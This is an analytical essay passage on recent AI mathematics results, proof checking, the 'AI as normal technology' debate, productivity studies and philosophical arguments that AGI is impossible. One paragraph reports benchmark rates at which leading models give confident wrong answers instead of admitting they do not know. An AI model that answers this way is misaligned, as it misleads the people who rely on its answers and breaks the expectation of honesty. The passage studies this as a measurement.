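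In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof published with it. Hansen also proves that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity when translating mathematical prose into a formal language. This is a good reason not to trust a written argument just because an AI has produced a Lean version of it. But the theorem needs only one valid proof of the right statement, and the Lean proof can be that proof even if the written one has gaps.

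The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for any of these results. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026) described the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that the institute's rules concern broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness.

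Mathematicians may take a while to understand the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first claimed more than 250,000, then said this was a joke. He also said that most of the proof was probably unnecessary, and he seems to have been right. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a version posted on 25 November that has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

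### Why it helps to be able to check the answer

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, and a company runs 10,000 attempts. About ten will be right, and the chance that at least one is right is 99.995%. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof picks out exactly those ten. If the company instead has to rely on a reviewer who accepts 1% of the wrong answers, the reviewer passes the ten right answers along with about 100 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven is right. Training a model on the accepted answers would mostly reinforce mistakes.

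Checks also stop the build-up of errors that makes long tasks hard for agents. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never complete a 100-step proof without an error. If a computer checks each step and the model retries any that fail, the model needs only about 111 single-step attempts to finish the proof.

OpenAI's agents seem to have managed without this kind of help on Navier–Stokes, since they found the proof before GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean. Presumably they judged most of the intermediate steps themselves, well enough to reach a correct result. This supports the optimists' case, because it suggests that skills learned on checkable problems can carry over to work that no computer has checked. Still, it is easier to tell whether a step in a proof follows than whether a business plan is good.

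Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He also answers the objection that AI companies solve whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for machines. He argues that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

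That is a good answer to the charge that the easy problems were picked afterwards, but it doesn't show how much work anyone can "definitely test". A company can find out within seconds whether a program runs faster, but it may take a year to find out whether hiring someone was a good idea, and even then nobody knows how the other candidate would have done.

### What people contributed

People chose the problems, wrote most of the earlier mathematics and built Mathlib. Mowshowitz reports Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Clay Mathematics Institute says recent breakthroughs in related mathematics had already raised hopes of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

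OpenAI also had a hint. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked in that area for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it started its agents on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Willison points out that just knowing an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars trying to find one first.

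OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, and the two proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

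In September, OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one that month. That changed quickly, as the later results show. But people posed all of these problems, and although a computer can check a proof, it cannot check whether a conjecture is worth proving. In December, Hassabis still thought that AI systems could not come up with a conjecture as original as Riemann's.

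### AI as a normal technology

Even if AI learns to do everything as well as it does mathematics, people still have to start using it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centred their argument on this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They think a normal technology can still be important, and count electricity and the internet as examples.

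*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into stages that move at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns these methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. *Adoption* is a person or company deciding to use a product. *Diffusion* is slower still, because organisations, professions and laws have to change before people can make full use of the technology. In his World Bank slides of the same name, Narayanan gives individuals using AI to make simple apps as an example of early adoption, and extreme personalisation as an example of adaptation.

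Electric power shows why the last stage can take so long. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity did little to raise productivity in American factories for about forty years. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the order of production. A better motor would not have helped an owner who had not yet reorganized the factory in this way.

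Individual use of AI should spread much faster than electricity did, because AI doesn't need new wiring and anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day it comes out. But reorganising a hospital or a court around AI is more like rebuilding a factory around electric power, and a faster model does little to speed up a change in the law.

Narayanan and Kapoor present slow change as the median outcome but give no probabilities, so their forecast is hard to score. They reject a sudden takeoff and think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. They do expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they expect controlling it to make up a growing share of people's work.

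### The position of November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described speed limits at every stage, including invention. By November 2026 they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but argue that human and organisational change will still set the pace.

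Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles, including many heads of AI companies, and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials are a bottleneck but ask whether researchers could speed them up, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers.

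Their new claim about AI itself is that there is a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. This is separate from the argument about diffusion, because companies might still take decades to reorganise even if AI caught up on open-ended tasks next year. Only the claim about the chasm bears directly on when AGI will arrive.

In a rough comparison of results already mentioned, the gap between AI's scores in mathematics and in freelance work grew from about 2.5 percentage points to about 82. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to 97.6%, while the share of real freelance projects that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark.

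Percentage points can mislead near 0% and 100%, so it helps to compare the odds of success too. The odds rose about 770-fold for the mathematics problems and sevenfold for the freelance projects. The two benchmarks cover different periods, and Epoch AI revised one of them, but the difference is far too large for these factors to explain. AI is getting better at both kinds of task, but the gap between them has widened.

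### What happens when people use AI at work

In the first half of 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

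A simple formula shows how a capable tool can slow people down. Let *T* be the time a task takes without AI, *c* the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work, and *s* the chance that the result is usable. If the person has to start again whenever the AI fails, the expected time is

c + (1 − s) × T

so AI saves time only if *c* is less than *s* × *T*. For a one-hour task and a 50% chance of success, 20 minutes of instructing and checking gives an expected time of 50 minutes, but 40 minutes gives 70, which is slower than working without AI. When a proof checker does the checking, *c* takes hardly any human time, so even a very low *s* can be worthwhile. This means that whether people can easily check an answer affects how useful AI is at work, as well as how quickly companies can train it.

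The 2025 result, which skeptics still quote, is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, concludes from a follow-up study that newer models probably did speed programmers up. The study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but this was too low because some programmers refused to take part and others left out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot.

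Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true speedup is 10/7.5, or 1.33. If the programmer leaves three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, METR measures 7/6, or 1.17. Many programmers had also begun running several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours may finish three tasks in that time, but timing each task separately records two hours for each. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable for measuring the speedup.

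Programming is relatively easy to check, and results are weaker in other professional work, such as Hong's office tasks and the freelance benchmark. By the formula, an agent that succeeds on 15.8% of freelance projects saves time on the average project only if instructing it and checking the result take less than 15.8% of the time a person would need to do the project. But success varies between projects, and a customer who knows which ones AI is good at can use it only for those.

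Factual mistakes add to the work of checking. Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they do not know. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. These percentages exclude the questions a model answered correctly, so a model that got 60 out of 100 right would give about 24 wrong answers at a rate of 59%, and one or two at a rate of 4%.

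This variation between leading models suggests that frequent guessing is partly a result of training choices, not a fixed limit of language models. A model that guesses less will also leave more questions unanswered, but an accountant or a doctor is usually better off with no answer than with a wrong one that seems right.

### Why the economy has hardly changed

AI assists with so few work tasks that its lack of any large effect on GDP or employment so far is easy to explain. Todd reports that the share was 5.7% at the end of 2025. If those tasks take up 5.7% of working time and AI makes them a quarter shorter, it saves about 1.4% of all working time. Even if people turned all the saved time into extra output, this would have added less than half a percentage point a year to growth since ChatGPT's release, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

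The spread of AI could still speed up. Todd forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027. Adoption of new technologies often follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds that a task uses the technology grow at a constant rate. If the share reaches 12% at the end of 2027 and follows this curve, it will pass 50% in late 2032. That would be much faster than factories' conversion to electricity, but assisting with a task is a much weaker standard than doing a job.

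Revenue has grown faster than use. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July, ahead of most forecasts, though that is still only about 0.1% of world output (roughly $110 trillion). This revenue is strong evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that AGI is near. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and after three more years at that rate its sales would exceed current world output. Either growth will slow sharply or AI will transform the economy, and revenue figures alone cannot show which.

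### Whether slow diffusion makes AGI less likely to be near

Optimists can accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion, because neither HLMI nor AGI as LEAP defines it requires companies to have reorganised around the system. A company could therefore release AGI in 2029 while most offices carried on much as before, with no visible effect on that year's employment figures.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies, because the early years of a very unusual technology might look much like those of an ordinary one. This is logically correct, but it also means that slow effects so far are not evidence that AI is unusual. A longer version of the reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan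 and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that is so, it has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

A system that could do a whole job might also spread faster than a tool that helps with parts of one. Electric motors could not adapt to existing factories, so owners had to rebuild around them. An AI worker could use the same email, documents and meetings as the person it replaced. This argument assumes that the AI can learn how a particular workplace operates, which current models do badly. The AI would also still face obstacles from law and trust. A hospital may need a licensed doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, however good the AI is.

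AI companies are an exception to slow diffusion because they can use their own models for research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. If AI can greatly speed up its own development, that could happen inside a few companies long before the rest of the economy has adapted. We can learn little about this possibility from evidence about office productivity, but AI's weakness at open-ended tasks counts against it, since much research is open-ended.

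Slow diffusion counts most heavily against the promise that AGI will quickly solve other problems, because regulators, factories and hospitals would also have to move much faster. The evidence from electricity and drug trials is more relevant to this promise than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But the speed of adoption can also affect when AGI arrives, because customers have to pay for the compute. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, depend on very fast growth in sales. If companies take ten years to reorganise around AI and buy only modest amounts of it in the meantime, developers may have to postpone their largest training runs, which would delay AGI as well as its effects.

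## Arguments that AGI cannot be built

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that nobody will ever build AGI, which would make the forecasts of 2027 and 2050 equally wrong. Their claim is stronger than doubting that scaling up language models will be enough, or thinking that AGI is a poor research goal.

People mean several things by "impossible" in this debate. Some tasks are impossible for any computer. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Other goals are impossible only with certain methods. Nobody can turn lead into gold by chemistry, for example, but physicists have done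 it with particle accelerators. People also call something impossible when they mean that nobody will manage it for a very long time.

A proof like Turing's, showing that no program could have general intelligence, would settle the debate about AGI. A proof that machines cannot learn general intelligence from data would refute Greg Brockman's view that text models will reach AGI, but would not rule out other designs. An argument that AGI is very difficult would only affect when to expect it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) divides objections to language models more finely. Critics may think that no program could do the task, that a program would take too long, that no amount of data would teach a model to do it, that the networks cannot represent the answer, or that crediting such a system with thought is a category error.

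### Tacit knowledge and life in the world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first to argue that computers could not become intelligent. The RAND Corporation, an important centre of early AI research, hired him as a consultant in 1964. The leaders of RAND's AI project thought his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", was nonsense and did not want it published, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Fjelland (2020) tells this story in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* and argues that Dreyfus was right.

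Dreyfus's argument is about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. Fjelland takes an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left. For a given tilt, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help them ride.

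The argument runs as follows:

1. Much of human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. People acquire this knowledge by having a body, growing up in a culture and acting in the world.
3. Computers do none of these things.
4. Computers therefore cannot acquire human-like general intelligence.

The argument's weakest point is its unstated assumption that tacit knowledge can be acquired only the way people acquire it. Dreyfus had a good reason to assume this in 1972, because programmers still had to write down the rules a computer followed, but machines that learn from examples removed that reason. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig objected that Dreyfus had shown only the limits of programs that follow logical rules and cannot learn, as Fjelland (2024) notes in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*.

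In the 2020 article, Fjelland accepts that computers can handle tacit knowledge, but only in an idealised world like that of the board game Go, which is very different from the one people live in. Expert Go players often cannot explain a judgement beyond saying that a position has "good shape". DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to make such judgements, first from 150,000 games between competent players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

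Language models make that reply much harder to defend, because they learn from text about almost everything people do. Premise 1 is still true, but it no longer describes an obstacle. Most English speakers cannot say why "big red bus" sounds right and "red big bus" sounds wrong, but a language model learns the difference without anyone stating the rule. Premise 2 describes fairly well how people learn, but the people who wrote the training text had bodies and childhoods, so a model can pick up second-hand much of what they learned. Premise 3 is true of a model that only produces text, but less true of an agent, which acts through its tools and observes the results.

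Fjelland tested his view on Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual prize for the most human-like program five times. He asked it whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku replied that the question was dumb but could not explain why, which any child could have done. Mitsuku worked mostly by matching users' messages to hand-written patterns, so Fjelland was testing the technology that Dreyfus had criticised. Current language models have no trouble with such a question.

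Fjelland makes the related argument that computers cannot answer causal questions because they cannot intervene in the world. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, for example, the doctor John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among the customers of one water company and 37 among those of another. These numbers alone did not prove that the water was to blame, because the customers might have differed in some other way that explained the deaths. Snow also intervened by sealing a pump that he suspected, and the epidemic ended.

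The objection is a good one against systems that learn only from a fixed set of examples. One image-recognition program could tell wolves from huskies with 90% accuracy, but it turned out to be detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. A coding agent, however, can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the fault is gone. GPT-6 Astra also had to work out what its own actions did in the games of ARC-AGI-3. So computers can now intervene, at least in software, though they still need robots or people for experiments on physical things.

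Another of Fjelland's examples, from the writer Theodore Roszak, is a skilled psychiatrist whose patients all keep getting worse because the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Their brain chemistry does not explain the decline, but the cause is obvious to anyone who knows where the office is. The example shows that understanding people requires knowing their situation, but not that a computer cannot know it, since anyone could tell the computer the location in one sentence.

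Some knowledge never gets into text, though. Someone who has worked at a company for ten years knows things about it that nobody has written down, and a violinist's skill is physical. These gaps matter most for high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work, and for jobs that depend on learning over months. They are good reasons to expect AGI to take longer than benchmark scores suggest. Even if Dreyfus was right that intelligence needs a body and a childhood, a robot that grew up among people might have both, so his argument could at most rule out AGI in a machine that never lives in the world.

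### Denning's version

The computer scientist Peter Denning restates the argument with language models in mind in his book *Turing's Mistake*. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the announcement from its publisher, Taylor & Francis, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. Denning calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can process only what is physically encoded, and he argues that nobody can encode tacit knowledge because nobody knows how people hold it.

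His evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, 250 times as many as Marvin Minsky had guessed a program might need to talk to a small child, but this was still not enough to make computers experts. This is strong evidence that people cannot write common sense down, but very weak evidence that a machine cannot learn it, because the adjustable values of a neural network are a physical encoding that no person had to write.

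Denning seems to accept this elsewhere. He expects neural networks to develop a machine form of tacit knowledge that people cannot understand. But if a network can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words, the representation problem does not stop machines from having tacit knowledge. Denning would have to show that machine tacit knowledge can never do what human tacit knowledge does. The difference between them does not establish that, because different kinds of knowledge could support the same abilities.

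He also argues that a robot could imitate a violinist without grasping how the musician feels, because it has no biological body. That may be true, and it would matter a great deal to the question of whether machines have experiences, but the LEAP panel defines AGI by how well a system does a job.

### Whether the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician who runs an AI business, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They make the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in detail before rejecting it. In a shorter form, it is:

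1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematics can model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Averaging a complex system's behaviour over time and space loses information, and what the system does next depends on more than its last step or two. One of their examples is conversation, where a reply may depend on a remark somebody made an hour earlier. The right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. Fjelland, who endorses their argument in a 2024 article, adds that nobody can make a mathematical model of even the most primitive living organism,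 because more than 100,000 kinds of molecule interact in it.

Landgrebe and Smith say approximate models are no use either, because their errors grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubled every second, it would be as large as the quantity itself after 20 seconds. A model of a person's brain might therefore stop matching it almost at once.

But the emulation could still behave like *a* brain. A weather model can produce realistic weather even though it cannot forecast the rain on a particular day next year. Two people can both be intelligent without being able to predict each other's next sentence. Rapaport points out that there is no generic brain to copy, so an exact emulation would have to reproduce one particular person. AGI, however, only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

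Premise 3 is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means going through the same steps, from simulating it, which means producing the same results. Two programs can sort the same list by different procedures, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain cells. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the moon is unreachable because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder can be long enough. That person may be right about ladders but overlooks rockets.

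He also questions why a model has to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. People are not perfect drivers, so a more sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if some are of a new kind. Every model leaves things out, and this is often what makes it useful. For example, a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas could never fly the balloon.

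No known method predicts complex systems in full, but premise 2 requires Landgrebe and Smith to show that no such method is possible. They say that they mean impossibility in the sense of the halting problem, but Turing gave a proof, while they mainly survey methods that fall short. They also cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such a method would need. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that the book takes its definition of complex systems from specialists who explicitly say that such systems are not beyond understanding.

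The book's claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation already looks wrong. By 2024 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he did not think it understood anything. A language model can also use everything still in its context, including a remark made an hour earlier, rather than only the last word or two.

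Rapaport's reply shows only that an imperfect model might be good enough. People have to test how imperfect a system can be and still do a job, and so far even the best agents fail at most real freelance projects. Rapaport also expected AGI to need hand-written logic alongside machine learning, which looks less certain now that language models can prove famous theorems. But his case against Landgrebe and Smith does not depend on that expectation. At most, they have shown that present mathematics is not enough to copy a brain exactly.

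### A formal proof about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof, which would be much harder to dismiss than an informal argument. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation and that a human-like program could therefore exist, but they argue that nobody can find one in a reasonable time by learning from data.

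They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has everything a real engineer lacks. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, with no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* of at most a given length such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

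Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above that chance. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

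This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, ten of which are human-like. A random choice would be human-like 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², or 0.01%, the program only has to be human-like 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method does not have to work every time either. It only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

The proof has two premises:

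1. If a fast method could solve AI-by-Learning, somebody could use it to solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, quickly too.
2. No fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Therefore, no fast method can solve AI-by-Learning.

A method counts as fast, or *tractable*, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A problem that no such method can solve is *intractable*. For *n* = 10, a method that takes *n*³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps both need about 1,000. For *n* = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times as fast would hardly help with the second method, because adding ten bits to the description would cancel the gain.

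The first premise is a reduction, a standard way to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. Anyone who can multiply can square a number, so if squaring were intractable, multiplying would be too. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of examples, each a string of *n* bits with a yes-or-no answer. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is intractable, under the usual assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

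Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this many times to find the best program. If a perfect program exists, the best one she finds should beat chance. Otherwise, no program should. With 100,000 fresh examples, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, give or take about 0.16 percentage points, so a program that was right 51% of the time would stand out. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts premise 2.

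If this proof applied to human behaviour, it would rule out far more than AGI within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to separate abilities, such as language and perception, and say that building the mind piece by piece would not help.

Even then, the theorem would cover only programs learned from examples of human behaviour, not a system that gets better at mathematics by checking its own proofs. AGI also does not have to be human-like in every respect, since an employer would be happy with an AI accountant that made fewer mistakes than people do. The theorem could therefore show that one way of building AGI would take impossibly long, but not that AGI is impossible.

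### What the proof leaves out

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in the first premise. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples of human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case Dr. Ingenia could not use it to solve that problem. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source. Computer scientists already knew that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

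The proof does not depend on the examples being about people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning then implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. In a simpler case he uses, a program has to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The reasoning implies that this is intractable too, but it is easy to learn, so the reasoning must contain an error.

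A toy example shows how a problem can be intractable in general and easy in the cases people care about. Suppose each situation is a string of 100 random bits and the answer is a single bit. In the easy version, the answer is always the bit at one fixed position, which the learner has to find. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong positions, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong one survives is less than 99/2²⁰, or about 0.01%. In the hard version, a good cipher with a secret 100-bit key produces the answer. A short program still gets every answer right, but if the cipher has no weakness, finding that program could mean trying about 10³⁰ keys.

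A method that has to work on every source of examples must break the cipher, so there is probably no fast one. But that doesn't settle whether a fast method exists for the easy version alone. To apply the theorem to AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is more like the cipher than the copied bit.

There is evidence that much of human behaviour is not like a cipher. Writing is human behaviour, and language models learn to predict it from examples. By the original Chinchilla formula, that model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14%, while a random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues respond to such evidence by saying that AI seems human-like only until it is tested rigorously. More rigorous tests do often reveal differences. But their theorem concerns programs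 that barely beat chance, and even simple tests show that language models predict text far better than that.

Guerzhoy cites one defence from van Rooij, the first author, that the proof allows only sources a computer can sample quickly, not completely arbitrary ones. This restriction excludes very little, since it still allows the cipher and strings of symbols that no person would produce.

One could also defend the proof by pointing out that people can carry out ciphers with pen and paper, so human behaviour does contain some intractable parts. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the working on paper, learning may become much easier. If they leave out the secret key, prediction may be impossible, but that failure is uninteresting because people cannot guess the output of a cipher without the key either, and no employer expects an assistant to do so.

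A proof would also have to account for a method's built-in assumptions. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were built on the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, which is usually true of photographs but useless for random dots. Nobody knows whether equally helpful assumptions exist for all of human thought. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof fails to show that AGI is unlearnable, not that AGI is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* also uses the proof as its example of a flawed argument whose mistake is easier to see when the argument is stated formally.

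### Impossible at which tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim that a system is generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much compute and time the system may use. This resembles the problem of telling whether behaviour is learnable, which may be impossible without knowing where the examples come from.

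Small changes in the mix of tasks can then change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose the standard is success on 90% of tasks and a system manages 92%. If 3% of the work shifts from tasks it always does well to tasks it always fails, its success rate falls to 89% and it is no longer AGI. Majumdar treats this as a deep limit on generality, but a small shift matters here only because the system was already close to the threshold. A person whose job changes can fall below a threshold in the same way.

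Majumdar also uses a result related to the halting problem to argue that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This would be an impossibility like the one Turing proved, but it would apply to certifying AGI rather than building it. Programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, even though no method works for all programs. Similarly, employers hire people without a procedure that could judge every possible applicant.

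People who say that AGI is impossible also have to name the tasks they think a machine can never do. An argument that a machine can never feel what a violinist feels is no evidence that a machine can never do 90% of an accountant's desk work.
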